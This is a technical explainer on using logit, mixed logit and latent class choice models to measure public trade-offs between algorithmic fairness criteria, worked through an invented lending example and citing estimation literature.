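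With more options, the same reasoning gives option i the probability exp(Vᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(Vⱼ) over all options. According to Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, Luce first derived this formula in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities, and Marley later showed that extreme-value errors lead to it.

The errors have a fixed spread, so the weights are measured relative to that spread. If one person's b_F and b_P are both twice another's, the two people care about the two gaps in the same proportion, but the first chooses more consistently.

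### Where the plain logit fails

In the plain logit, everyone has the same weights. Suppose instead that people disagree about how much false positives matter. Everyone has b_P = 0.05, but b_F is 0 for a third of people, 0.04 for another third and 0.08 for the rest.

| Weight on the false positive gap | V, equal-precision design | V, equal-error design | Chance of choosing equal-error once | Chance of choosing it twice running |
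|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.89 | 0.29 | 0.085 |
| 0.04 | −0.84 | −0.89 | 0.49 | 0.238 |
| 0.08 | −1.68 | −0.89 | 0.69 | 0.473 |
| Average of the three | | | 0.49 | 0.265 |

One third of the public is almost indifferent between the two designs, another third leans clearly towards equal error rates, and the remaining third leans just as clearly towards equal precision. A plain logit fitted to these choices would put b_F close to 0.04 for everyone, wrongly suggesting that the public as a whole is almost indifferent.

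The plain logit also treats two choices by one person as if different people had made them. The chance of choosing the equal-error design twice running would then be 0.239, the square of the single-choice probability of about 0.49. The true figure is 0.265, because someone who has chosen it once probably has a higher b_F and is more likely to choose it again. If six tasks offered this same choice, 4.0% of people would pick the equal-error design every time, compared with 1.4% if their choices were independent. Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, regard such correlation as inevitable, since a person's experiences and preferences carry over from one choice to the next. According to the UK Department for Transport's *Mixed Logit Models* (2014), which is guidance for travel forecasting, ignoring the correlation doesn't bias the estimated weights but makes them look more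 precise than they are. A fairness survey could therefore report a clear public preference that its data don't support.

Another weakness of the plain logit is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between two options' probabilities never depends on which other options are available. In the standard example, half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. If an identical blue bus starts running, the plain logit predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. In reality, the drivers would keep driving and the two buses would split the existing passengers.

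The lender could face the same situation if a second vendor offered a program with the same figures as the equal-error design. The plain logit predicts that support for the equal-precision design will fall from 51% to 34%, although people who prefer equal precision have no new reason to change their minds. A mixed logit with the three types of people in the table predicts 36%, which is only slightly better because these people choose so erratically. If all their weights were five times as large, support would fall from 52% to 46%, while a plain logit starting from the same 52% would predict 35%. This difference between the models doesn't show up while respondents see only pairs, but it matters when a researcher uses the results to predict choices among three or more systems, or adds a "neither" option to each task.

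### Averaging over people's weights

The mixed logit replaces the single set of weights with a distribution. Let β stand for all of one person's weights, L(i; β) for the logit probability that a person with those weights chooses option i, and f(β) for the distribution of weights in the population. The probability that a randomly drawn person chooses i is

P(i) = ∫ L(i; β) f(β) dβ

This is an average of logit probabilities in which common weights count more than rare ones. The 0.49 in the bottom row of the table is such an average over three equally common values of b_F.

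For a person's whole sequence of T choices, the model multiplies the probabilities before averaging:

P(i₁, …, i_T) = ∫ L₁(i₁; β) × … × L_T(i_T; β) f(β) dβ

The order of squaring and averaging matters, as the Department for Transport warns. Squaring each type's probability and then averaging gives 0.265, while averaging first and then squaring gives 0.239, the figure for two strangers. The formula also assumes that a person's weights stay the same throughout the survey, so it cannot represent respondents who form a view on false positives partway through. The integral usually has no closed-form solution, so software approximates it by simulation.

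The researcher estimates the distribution, typically its mean and spread, and the spread measures how much people disagree. One choice per person reveals little about the spread. If each person chooses once and 49% choose the equal-error design, a model with three types of people fits that figure no better than a model in which everyone is identical. *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) reports a simulation of 1,000 choices among three options, in which half the population cared only about one attribute and half only about another. A statistical test for varying tastes, at the 5% significance level, detected the disagreement in only 40% of repetitions. The plain logit's estimates were close to the average weights, as if everyone cared equally about both attributes. In another simulation, half the people had a weight of −0.5 on an attribute and half had 1.5,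 and the test detected the difference only 8% of the time. A fairness survey therefore needs several choices from each respondent to measure disagreement.

### Correlated weights

So far only b_F has varied. If b_P also varies, the researcher has to decide whether to let the two weights be correlated. The following two populations have the same average weights, 0.04 for the false positive gap and 0.05 for the precision gap.

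In one population, half the people have b_F = 0 and b_P = 0.08, and the other half have b_F = 0.08 and b_P = 0.02, so the people who care more about false positives care less about precision. The first half choose the equal-error design 19% of the time, and the second half choose it 79% of the time.

In the other population, half the people have b_F = 0 and b_P = 0.02, and the other half have b_F = 0.08 and b_P = 0.08, so people who dislike one gap more also dislike the other more. The first half choose the equal-error design 41% of the time, and the second half choose it 56% of the time.

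Overall support is 49% whether the weights are negatively or positively correlated. A negative correlation splits people between ProPublica's side and Northpointe's, while a positive one separates people who mind unfairness a good deal from people who mind it less. A model that forces the weights to be independent cannot distinguish these two populations.

McFadden and Train allow weights to be correlated by writing a person's weights as the average weights plus a few hidden factors, each of which can shift several weights at once. A general dislike of unequal treatment would be one such factor. Weights can also be positively correlated because careful respondents answer with less noise, which makes all their weights larger. Allowing correlation means estimating more parameters. With six attributes, a model of independent normal weights has 12 parameters, a mean and a spread for each weight,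 and allowing every pair to be correlated raises this to 27.

### What the approximation theorem guarantees

Researchers often justify the mixed logit by its flexibility, citing a theorem by McFadden and Train. The theorem applies to any random utility model in which attributes and personal characteristics stay within finite limits, utility is a bounded, continuous function of its inputs, the number of options has a maximum, and exact ties have zero probability. For any such model and any margin of error, however small, some mixed logit gives choice probabilities within that margin of the model's for every set of options.

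The theorem does not cover the model that most surveys use. Its proof uses new variables made from as many powers and products of the original attributes as necessary, while the usual survey model is a weighted sum of the original attributes. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) makes this distinction and explains that the simpler version is popular because researchers can estimate it.

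The simpler version cannot predict that a majority prefers a compromise design to both extremes, even though a majority could reasonably prefer it. Suppose the lender could also have a program halfway between its two designs, with a false positive gap of 10.5 points and a precision gap of 8.9. Its V is then the average of the other two for every person, whatever their weights. A person who chooses the compromise over the equal-precision design with probability 0.7 must therefore choose it over the equal-error design with probability 0.3. The two probabilities add up to one for every person, and so do their averages over any distribution of weights, so they cannot both exceed one half.

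Chang, Narita and Saito (2022), in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, identified exactly when this kind of failure occurs for a fixed list of options. A model with random weights can approximate every random utility model arbitrarily closely, across all the smaller sets drawn from the list, only if no option's attributes equal a weighted sum of the other options' attributes with weights adding up to one. The compromise breaks this condition because it is half of one design plus half of the other. With two attributes, any list of four or more options breaks it. In sales data on four DVDs with two characteristics, Chang and colleagues found that the usual mixed logit could not closely reproduce half of the possible rankings.

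Adding squared gaps to V would let the model represent a preference for compromises. A researcher could also add a variable that equals one when a gap exceeds a threshold, such as five points. This would suit respondents who, like auditors, consider a gap harmless up to some tolerance. In the usual model, an increase from zero to five points matters as much as an increase from 20 to 25. Each addition means more parameters to estimate from the survey data.

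McFadden and Train also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't specify which distribution to use or how many terms to include, and that the data may not be enough to identify the right model. They allow the mixed logit to be read as only a flexible approximation to choice probabilities. On that reading, a good fit doesn't establish that the estimated distribution matches people's actual weights.

### Choosing the distribution

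The researcher has to choose the shape of f(β) before estimating it. Salvadé and Hillel call this one of the model's weaknesses because the assumption is strong and may not match reality. The table shows four common shapes, all with the same mean and spread as the three types in the lending example. In that example, a third of people give the false positive gap no weight.

| Distribution of b_F | Share who prefer a larger gap (below 0) | Share who hardly care (0 to 0.01) | Weight exceeded by 1 person in 100 |
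|---|---|---|---|
| Three types, as in the example | 0% | 33% | none above 0.08 |
| Normal | 11% | 7% | 0.116 |
| Log-normal | 0% | 6% | 0.163 |
| Triangular | 13% | 7% | 0.109 |
| Uniform | 15% | 9% | 0.095 |

The normal distribution is the usual starting point for describing how the weight on an attribute varies between people. It is unbounded, so it always implies that some people want more of the attribute and others want less. McFadden and Train give an extreme case from a survey of 4,654 people about cars. The average weight on size was 1.4 and the standard deviation 7.5, which implies that 42% of people prefer a smaller car. That is believable for cars, but for fairness it depends on the attribute. Hardly anyone wants a lender to reject more applicants who would repay, but someone who thinks a named group has had unfair advantages might welcome a gap that works against that group.

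If the researcher enters the gap as a harm, the log-normal distribution rules out weights with the wrong sign, because all its values are positive. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this reason in a mixed logit of people's choices between chatbot answers. People in that model vary in how sharply they distinguish a better answer from a worse one, a quantity that cannot be negative. The drawback of the log-normal is its long upper tail. In the table, it gives one person in 100 more than four times the average weight, although nobody in the example has more than twice the average. The Department for Transport warns that such tails can produce extreme valuations.

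Triangular and uniform distributions are bounded, so they avoid extreme weights. They do not fix the sign unless the researcher also sets the lower limit at zero, which can make the public appear more united than it is. For example, a symmetric triangular distribution from 0 to 0.08 has the right average but only half the true spread.

None of these distributions can represent the third of people who reject the false positive criterion outright. Each is continuous, so it assigns zero probability to a weight of exactly zero. The model therefore places people who think the gap in false positive rates is irrelevant among those who care slightly about it and, except under the log-normal, those who want it larger.

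### Latent classes

A latent class model assigns people to a few unseen classes and estimates each class's size and weights. McFadden and Train treat it as a mixed logit whose distribution of weights consists of a few separate points. The lending example is a latent class model with three equal classes, and the probability of a sequence of choices is the classes' probabilities for that sequence, averaged in proportion to class shares. The model can represent people with uncompromising views because a class can have a weight of zero or a very large one. But everyone within a class has identical weights, and the researcher has to choose the number of classes, usually by comparing how well models with different numbers fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters.

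Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, fitted such a model to 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each person made 11 choices between two AI systems described by ethical principles such as privacy, fairness and solidarity. The model with four classes fitted best. In the largest class, with 47% of people, the coefficient on fairness was 0.03 relative to solidarity. If two systems differed only in that one offered fairness and the other solidarity, these people would choose the fair one 51% of the time. In the next largest class, with 32% of people, the coefficient was 0.59, and they would choose the fair one 64% of the time.

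Carroll and colleagues call the largest class "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members trust institutions to oversee AI, since responsibility was the only principle that affected their choices. The coefficients would fit equally well if these people had clicked at random, because random clicking would also produce weights near zero on everything and put them in the same class.

The study also fitted a mixed logit with normally distributed weights. This model matched the data worse than the plain logit, and Carroll and colleagues concluded that the extra complexity did not help. But a mixed logit whose weights have no spread is a plain logit, so a properly fitted mixed logit can never match the data worse. The result therefore points to a problem with the specification or the fitting, and is not evidence that people agree. The four-class model's much better fit suggests that they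 disagree.

Some researchers fix a class's weight at zero and read the size of that class as the share of people who ignored the attribute. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that this exaggerates indifference. If the only weights available are zero and one other value, people who care a little may fit better at zero. One earlier study had implied that 90% of respondents ignored cost. In three sets of survey data, Hess and colleagues found that the model fitted better when they estimated both weights freely instead of fixing one at zero. They also tried a combined model, with one class at zero and a continuous distribution of weights for everyone else. This greatly reduced the estimated share who ignored an attribute, in some cases to zero.

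The combined model would suit a fairness survey, where the share of people who consider a criterion irrelevant is worth knowing. But even a respondent who gives a criterion exactly zero weight may not consider it irrelevant. *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys* (Hess, 2014) reports that some researchers see ignored attributes as a sign that a survey has overburdened people. In the six-row lending table, a respondent could skip the precision rows because they seem irrelevant or because they are hard to understand.

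### People who refuse to trade

Some people think no gain in precision could justify unequal false positive rates. The model can't represent them with a finite weight b_F on the gap in those rates, because under any finite weight a large enough improvement in precision would outweigh the gap. Their preferences also fall outside McFadden and Train's theorem, since their utility would have to drop abruptly as soon as a gap appeared.

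A survey may not be able to identify people who would never accept a larger false positive gap in exchange for a smaller precision gap. Suppose the two programs in every pair differ by at least five points in the false positive gap and at most 20 points in the precision gap. Anyone whose b_F is more than four times their b_P will then choose the program with the smaller false positive gap every time, apart from errors. Someone who would accept one more point of false positive gap for a six-point reduction in the precision gap therefore gives the same answers as someone who would never accept any increase.

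The distribution chosen for the weights determines how the model represents respondents who refuse to trade one fairness criterion for another. A normal or log-normal distribution has to widen to cover their extreme weights, which changes the estimates for everyone else. A bounded distribution assigns them its highest weight, which implies that they would accept some trade-off. A latent class model can put them in a separate class, but if they never choose against their preferred criterion, a larger weight always fits their choices slightly better, so the estimated weight grows without limit.

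According to *A Taboo Trade Off model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, even most models built on other decision rules, such as avoiding regret, assume that people will trade one attribute for another. Psychologists following Philip Tetlock dispute this, arguing that people find some trades morally wrong in themselves. In *Taboo trade-off aversion*, Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018) therefore added a penalty to the logit formula, which subtracts a fixed amount of utility from any option that involves a taboo trade, separately from the value of its attributes. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, tested a model of this kind on health decisions, where the typical taboo is trading lives for money.

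A lending survey could use such a penalty if it included the bank's profit as an attribute, because some people would object to any program that earned more by treating groups less equally. The penalty fits less well when both sides of the trade-off concern fairness, as with false positives and precision, because neither is obviously the sacred value. A large enough benefit can still outweigh the penalty, so it represents reluctance rather than absolute refusal.

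People may also screen options before weighing them. *Logic-Logit* (Zhang, Ren and Li, 2026) models choices with rules that join conditions by "and" and "or", such as requiring a house to be affordable and near either a good school or work. In a fairness survey, someone's rule might be that neither error rate may differ between groups by more than ten points. If both programs in a pair break the rule, that person can answer honestly only if the survey offers "neither".

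To find out how many people refuse to trade, a researcher can include a few pairs with very lopsided terms, such as a false positive gap one point larger in exchange for a precision gap 20 points smaller. People who still decline may accept an even more lopsided trade, but an auditor needs to know what they would accept only if such a trade is possible with a real system.

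## Estimating the model and reading trade-off rates

Researchers estimate a mixed logit by searching for the means and spreads of the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. When the weights are normal or log-normal, the integral over them has no closed form, so software approximates it with random draws, a method called simulated maximum likelihood.

### Maximum likelihood by simulation

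1. The software starts from a guess at the mean and spread of every weight.
2. For one respondent, it draws a set of weights from that distribution.
3. It calculates the logit probability of each choice the respondent made and multiplies these probabilities together.
4. It repeats this for many draws and averages the products.
5. It takes the logarithm of the average and adds up the logarithms for all respondents. The total is the simulated log-likelihood.
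6. It changes the means and spreads in whichever direction raises the total, and stops when no small change raises it further.

Suppose a respondent chose the equal-error design in both of two identical tasks. Everyone's weight on the precision gap is 0.05, and four draws of the weight on the false positive gap are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. The probabilities of choosing the equal-error design twice are then 0.11, 0.19, 0.29 and 0.41. Their average is 0.25, so this respondent adds −1.38 to the total log-likelihood. A higher estimate of the mean weight on the false positive gap would raise this respondent's contribution and lower that of people who chose the equal-precision design, so the best estimate balances these two effects.

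Four draws are far too few. Random draws also tend to cluster, leaving parts of the distribution empty, so most software uses Halton sequences, which fill the gaps systematically. The simplest one runs 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, and so on. The software treats each fraction as a percentile of the weight's distribution, so 1/2 gives the median weight. Each additional weight uses a sequence built on a different prime number.

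*Destination Drone* (2026), a study of how Japanese consumers choose between delivery services, tried several numbers of draws and chose 500 Halton draws to balance accuracy against computing time. In *logitr* (2022), a paper introducing a free estimation package, Helveston timed a model with four normal weights at 3 seconds with 50 draws and 39 seconds with 1,000. Computing time for a model this small is short enough that a researcher can keep increasing the number of draws until the estimates stop changing.

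### When the search stops in the wrong place

The log-likelihood of a plain logit has a single peak, so any search that keeps climbing will find it. The log-likelihood of a mixed logit may have several peaks. The software stops at whichever one it reaches and usually reports success, even if another is higher.

Hole and Yoo (2017), in *The use of heuristic optimization algorithms to facilitate maximum simulated likelihood estimation*, call the choice of starting values crucial for this reason. They first search widely for promising starting points and then maximize the likelihood from those. Helveston's package runs the search from several random starting points and keeps the best result. Haering and Bierlaire (2025) look for starting points by calculating where individual respondents would be indifferent between options. Across 100 random samples, their method substantially improved the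 fit of latent class models compared with a leading estimation package.

According to Hess, Bunch and Daly (2025), in *Get me out of this hole*, most analysts seem to ignore the risk that estimation stops at a local optimum. Their remedy uses the profile likelihood, which involves fixing one parameter at a series of values and re-estimating all the others each time. If the model fits better at any of these values than at the original estimates, the original search stopped at a local optimum. On a well-known survey dataset, Hess and colleagues used this method to find better solutions for both latent class and mixed logit models, with potentially quite different policy implications. An auditor given a single set of estimates should therefore ask how many starting points the researcher tried. A mixed logit that fits worse than a plain logit, as in the survey by Carroll and colleagues, is a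 clear warning sign.

### Hierarchical Bayes

Bayesian estimation samples plausible values of the weights instead of searching for the values that maximize the likelihood. The researcher begins with a prior distribution for the population's average weights and their spread. The computer then repeatedly draws each respondent's weights given that person's choices and the current population distribution, then the population averages given everyone's weights, and then the spread. The researcher discards the early draws and uses the rest to estimate how plausible each value is given the data.

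This "hierarchical" approach gives estimates for the population and for each respondent at once, and its results remain usable in small samples if the prior is sensible. It can also appear to have converged when it hasn't, because the draws may stay in one region and miss another. Researchers check for this by running several chains from different starting points. The cycle is also slow for large datasets. *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice* (2026) replaces the long run of draws with a simpler distribution fitted by optimization, and uses it to estimate separate coefficients for each store in data on pasta sales.

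### Weight and noise

A logit measures weights relative to the noise, so neither method can separate how much people care from how consistently they answer. In Helveston's notation, where σ is the size of the random part of utility,

estimated weight = true weight / σ

Suppose one group of respondents reads the lending table carefully. Its estimated weights are 0.08 on the false positive gap and 0.05 on the precision gap, and it chooses the equal-error design 69% of the time. A second group cares just as much about both gaps but skims the table, so the noise in its choices is four times as large. Its estimated weights are 0.02 and 0.0125, and it chooses the equal-error design 55% of the time. A researcher who compared the weights directly would conclude that the second group cares little about unfairness. If that group were mostly older people, or people reading in a second language, the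 researcher might report that they are indifferent to fairness when they had only found the table hard to read.

The ratio of the two weights is 1.6 in both groups, so ratios can be compared even when the weights themselves cannot. The pattern across attributes also helps distinguish noise from indifference to fairness. Noise shrinks all of a group's weights in the same proportion, whereas indifference would shrink the weights on the gaps but not, say, the weight on the total number of wrong decisions.

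Bogiatzis-Gibbons plans to check consistency with the repeated task at the end of the children's social care survey, and cites evidence that only about 80% of people answer such repeats consistently. The protocol allows people who pass and fail this check to have different weights. But someone who is indifferent between two programs will also switch about half the time, so failing the check does not prove carelessness. Repeating a task in which one program is clearly better would be more informative.

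The shape of the random errors can also make the estimates misleading. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) simulated choices by people whose errors were skewed in different directions. In the mixed-logit estimates, these differences in skew sometimes appeared as disagreement about the attributes, mainly when people chose among seven or more options. Surveys that offer two options at a time avoid this problem, because the difference between two such errors has the same distribution whichever way they are skewed.

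### From coefficients to trade-off rates

Only ratios can be compared across groups, so the useful result of a fairness survey is a trade-off rate. Let r = b_F / b_P be the number of points of precision gap that a person would accept to reduce the false positive gap by one point. If b_F = 0.04 and b_P = 0.05, then r = 0.8.

For the lender, switching to the equal-error design removes 21 points of false positive gap and adds 17.8 points of precision gap. The switch is worthwhile for anyone whose rate exceeds 17.8 / 21, or about 0.85, so a rate of 0.8 is slightly too low.

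Whether the survey can tell 0.8 from 0.85 depends on the standard error, which researchers usually calculate by the delta method. For a ratio, it gives

SE(r) = r × √[ (SE_F / b_F)² + (SE_P / b_P)² − 2 × Cov / (b_F × b_P) ]

where Cov is the covariance between the two estimates. If the standard errors are 0.005 and 0.006 and the estimates are uncorrelated, SE(r) is 0.14. If they have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 0.10, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 0.99. This survey could not say which design the average respondent prefers, although both weights are clearly above zero. To put 0.8 and 0.85 two standard errors apart, the researcher would need about 17 times as many people.

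In Helveston's example of 2,412 yogurt purchases, shoppers valued one brand over another by the equivalent of 2.00 in price, with a standard error of 0.14. Leaving the covariance out of the formula would have nearly doubled the standard error, to 0.26.

Helveston's package instead calculates standard errors by drawing many pairs of coefficients from their estimated distribution and computing the ratio for each. For the yogurt data, the result almost exactly matches that of the delta method. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, nevertheless advises against simulating the standard errors of ratios, explaining that the delta method gives the correct large-sample standard error for a maximum likelihood estimate.

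Using a single rate also assumes that every point of a gap matters equally. Suppose instead that people disproportionately dislike large false positive gaps, so the harm is 0.002 times the square of the gap, while the harm from the precision gap is still 0.05 per point. At a false positive gap of 21 points, removing one more point is worth about 1.7 points of precision gap. Multiplying that rate by 21 gives a value of 35 points for removing the whole gap, but the true figure is 17.6, because each further point matters less as the gap closes. For changes as large as a switch between designs, the researcher has to calculate the full difference in utility.

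### When people's rates vary

The 0.8 above is the ratio of two fixed weights. In a mixed logit, both weights vary across people, and the distribution of their ratio can have extreme values or no finite mean.

Suppose b_P is normally distributed with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02. About 1% of people then have a weight below 0.005, and some have a weight just above or below zero. Someone with b_F = 0.04 has a trade-off rate of 400 if b_P = 0.0001, and −400 if b_P = −0.0001. These two people would make nearly the same choices, yet such extreme rates dominate the average. The ratio of two normal weights has no mean or finite variance, so the average trade-off rate in a simulated population does not converge as the researcher simulates more people. In Helveston's yogurt example, giving the price weight a normal distribution increased the variance of the valuations by two orders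 of magnitude.

One solution is to let every weight vary except the one in the denominator. Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa (2025), in *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, did this in a survey of 2,400 Japanese officials and company employees, who chose between programs to encourage walking. The weights on the programs' results followed normal distributions, while the weight on cost differed only between officials and employees. Doing the same in the lending survey would mean assuming that everyone minds the precision gap equally, which rules out much of the disagreement the survey is supposed to measure.

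A better solution is to rewrite the utility so that the rate itself is one of the quantities being estimated:

V = −b_P × [ (gap in precision) + r × (gap in false positive rates) ]

The researcher now chooses a distribution for r, for example a normal one with a mean near 0.8, and so avoids dividing by a number near zero. Economists call this willingness-to-pay space, because the attribute outside the ratio is usually a price. Hess points out that any attribute can take that role, so a fairness survey does not have to value discrimination in money. Bogiatzis-Gibbons plans to measure trade-offs in children's cases and to report how many correct decisions people would give up for a more transparent program.

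Hess also corrects a common belief that this is a rival model that fits better or worse. If the weights are the same for everyone, both ways of writing the utility give identical fit, rates and standard errors, and any difference means that an estimation search has failed. The same is true of latent class models, unless a class gives the denominator no weight at all. That exception matters here because a class that cares about false positives but not at all about precision has no finite trade-off rate, so it can appear only in the ordinary version of the model.

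When weights vary continuously, the results usually differ because the researcher has made assumptions about different quantities. The least obvious assumption is independence. Suppose r and b_P are independent, r has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and b_P has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.025. Then their product, b_F, has a correlation of 0.67 with b_P. The researcher has thus assumed from the start that people who mind one gap more also tend to mind the other more, which leaves little room for opposing camps like ProPublica's and Northpointe's. If b_F and b_P are instead independent log-normals with equal spreads on the log scale, the log of r has a correlation of −0.71 with the log of b_P.

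Estimating the correlations fixes this. Hess proves that log-normal weights with all correlations left free give exactly the same model either way. Log-normal weights also keep the ratio's mean and variance finite, though they rule out anyone who prefers a larger gap. The search for estimates is harder, however, because the rewritten utility multiplies parameters together and is more sensitive to starting values.

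If trust in the lender changes only b_P in the rewritten formula, the change scales everything in the brackets equally and cancels out of every trade-off rate. To find out whether people who trust the lender make different trade-offs, the researcher has to let trust change a term inside the brackets. Hess shows that this kind of model can represent differences in price sensitivity between groups in this way, which Helveston had said it could not do.

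### One person's likely weights

The estimated distribution describes how weights vary across the population. Combined with one respondent's choices, it also indicates where that person probably falls in the distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a respondent has a particular set of weights, given their choices, is proportional to how common those weights are in the population times the probability that someone with those weights would make those choices.

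In the example with three equally common types, b_F is 0, 0.04 or 0.08. After a respondent chooses the equal-error design once, the chances that they are each type become 20%, 33% and 47%. After they choose it six times out of six, the chances are 0.5%, 11% and 88%, and their expected b_F is 0.075.

These individual estimates lean towards the population average, especially when a person has answered few questions. This makes them more accurate on average than estimates from each person's answers alone, but it understates how much people disagree. In the example, everyone's expected b_F after a single task is either 0.030 or 0.051, while the true values range from 0 to 0.08. Anyone who wants the share of people whose trade-off rate is above 0.85 should calculate it from the estimated population distribution, not by counting individual estimates.

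Individual estimates are most useful for prediction. In *Flexibility without foresight*, Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025) found that mixed logit and latent class models fit existing choices better than simpler models but forecast new ones no better, except when the forecast used each person's own earlier choices, which exist only for people who took the survey. A mixed logit fitted to a few thousand respondents therefore describes their disagreement better than a simpler model does, but it may not better predict what share of the wider public would back a lending program that the survey never showed.

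### What the AMCE measures instead

Political scientists usually analyze the same kind of data by estimating average marginal component effects (AMCEs), which don't require a model of utility. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) describes an AMCE as the effect of changing one attribute from a reference level to another, averaged over respondents, the levels of the option's other attributes, and the options it is compared with.

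If the survey drew all levels independently, a level's AMCE is the share of options with that level that people chose, minus the share of options with the reference level that they chose. An ordinary regression of choices on indicators for the levels gives all the AMCEs at once, with standard errors clustered by respondent because each person answered several tasks.

This assumes that a person's choice depends only on the options shown in that task, that earlier tasks do not influence later ones, that the order of the options does not matter, and that the levels are assigned at random. It does not require assumptions about the distribution of weights or the noise, and preferences need not be additive. This is an advantage over the mixed logit, whose trade-off rates depend on how accurate its formula for utility is.

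The AMCE depends, however, on which other options the survey included. Suppose everyone has the weights 0.04 and 0.05, and each program has a false positive gap of either 0 or 21 points. If the precision gap is either 0 or 10 points, the AMCE of closing the false positive gap is 19.3 percentage points. If it is either 0 or 40, the AMCE falls to 14.5 even though preferences are the same, because precision now decides more of the choices. Dividing the AMCE per point of false positive gap by the AMCE per point of precision gap gives a trade-off rate of 0.81 in the first survey and 0.75 in the second, so this ratio only approximates the true rate of 0.80. Careless answers also reduce AMCEs, so using AMCEs does not solve the problem of comparing groups.

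*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the approach to a survey in which 14,239 people each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The paper reports AMCEs and marginal means (how often people chose a proposal with a given feature), and compares them across subgroups defined in advance. To predict support for whole packages, it fits a regression that adds up the effects of the separate features, so this step also assumes additivity.

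The AMCE is well suited to testing whether closing a gap raises support on average across a known set of programs. The mixed logit is needed to estimate how much precision people would give up, how much they disagree for reasons the researcher has not measured, and whether people who mind one gap also mind the other. Researchers disagree about whether an AMCE shows what a majority wants, and the answer matters when someone has to turn many people's preferences into one criterion.

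For fairness measures, randomization is the hardest assumption to meet because precision cannot vary on its own among possible systems. A survey restricted to possible systems can still estimate the AMCE of any attribute it varies independently, such as the cutoff for group B. Researchers can try to separate precision from the error rates with a mixed logit, but the estimates then depend heavily on using the right formula for utility.

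### A planned sequence of models

Because the protocol for the children's social care survey fixes the models in advance, the researcher cannot choose one for its conclusions. Bogiatzis-Gibbons plans to fit four:

1. a plain logit
2. a mixed logit with independent normal weights
3. a mixed logit with correlated normal weights, if the search converges
4. a mixed logit with log-normal weights on the two kinds of mistake, since presumably everyone wants fewer of them, and normal weights on the procedural safeguards.

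The researcher then refits the models in willingness-to-pay space and adds respondents' age, education, and trust in social workers and institutions. Under the protocol, the researcher will report the results of every model, along with AMCEs.

To compare the models, it uses three measures of fit that penalize extra parameters. With k parameters, n observations and a log-likelihood of LL,

AIC = 2k − 2LL and BIC = k × ln(n) − 2LL

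and lower values are better. The third measure, adjusted McFadden R², is 1 − (LL − k) / LL₀, where LL₀ is the log-likelihood of a model with no attributes. It always ranks models in the same order as AIC, because both depend only on LL − k.

The AIC and BIC penalties can differ greatly. If the two counts of mistakes enter as plain numbers, the survey has seven weights, so the plain logit has 7 parameters, the independent mixed logit 14 and the correlated one 35. With 2,211 people making six choices each, the correlated model has to raise the log-likelihood by 21 to beat the independent model on AIC, but by about 100 on BIC. A researcher whose main question is whether people form opposing camps should report the correlated model even if its BIC is worse.

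Two parts of the plan would need tightening for a fairness survey. In the second and third models, the weights on mistakes are normally distributed and also serve as denominators, so the trade-off rates will have the wild tails described above. And if the correlated model does not converge, the protocol suggests changes such as varying the error tolerance. Loosening it can make the software report convergence sooner without bringing the estimates any closer to the highest point of the likelihood. Trying many starting points is safer. The refitted plain logit also serves as a check, because its trade-off rates must match those of the original.

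### Testing the method on invented respondents

Researchers can test the analysis by inventing respondents with known weights, having a computer generate survey answers from those weights, and checking whether the analysis recovers them. They can't run this check on real people, whose true weights are unknown.

Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, ran an unusually large test of this kind on a model of how people think scarce humanitarian aid should be shared. The model is related to the latent class model and has eight sets of weights on seven ethical criteria. Nowak specified a population of eight moral types in advance and generated 98 million usable choices through the same software that runs the real survey. He also set pass marks for sixteen checks before training the model, and did not give it the planted values.

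The model passed all sixteen checks. It recovered the exact ranking of the seven criteria and sorted the invented people into types fairly well, scoring 0.67 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. Nowak also reports that the model exaggerated one of the planted differences between cultures, and passed that check only because it set a loose minimum. Two other checks were easier than their titles suggested.

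The test used far more data than any survey will provide. Nowak expects the real study to yield several thousand comparisons for each part of the sample, and has registered a hierarchical Bayes mixed logit as the comparison model at that scale. So far, the real survey has only 206 responses from 12 people, all from internal testing. The simulated respondents also chose by much the same rule the model assumes, a weighted sum of criteria plus extreme-value noise. Success under those conditions shows that the estimation works, but it is not evidence that real people weigh the criteria this way.

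A researcher planning the lending survey should therefore run the test several hundred times, using the actual tasks and the intended sample size. If the planted trade-off rate is 0.8, the estimates should center on 0.8, and about 95% of the confidence intervals should contain it. The researcher should then deliberately break the model's assumptions, for instance by making a tenth of the invented respondents refuse any increase in the false positive gap and another tenth answer at random. The resulting shift in the estimated rate away from 0.8 indicates how much such people could distort the real result.

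## What choice experiments about algorithms have found

In most choice experiments about algorithms, people care more about how many mistakes a system makes than about how evenly those mistakes fall on different groups. People will still accept some extra mistakes in return for equality, and two of the experiments roughly estimate how many. None of the experiments includes a choice between equal error rates and equal precision, which is the choice the invented lender faces.

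### The value of equal false positive rates

Bansak and Paulson recruited their 9,030 respondents in mid-2022 from an online panel, matching them to US census figures on age, income, race and other traits. About 4,800 people judged bail decisions and about 4,200 judged bank loans, and everyone had passed two attention checks.

Bansak and Paulson used a linear regression to estimate how much the probability that people choose a decision-maker changes when one of its figures rises by one percentage point. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

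| One point more of | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime rate or default rate | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| False positive rate, white people | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| False positive rate, minorities | −0.8 | −3.6 |
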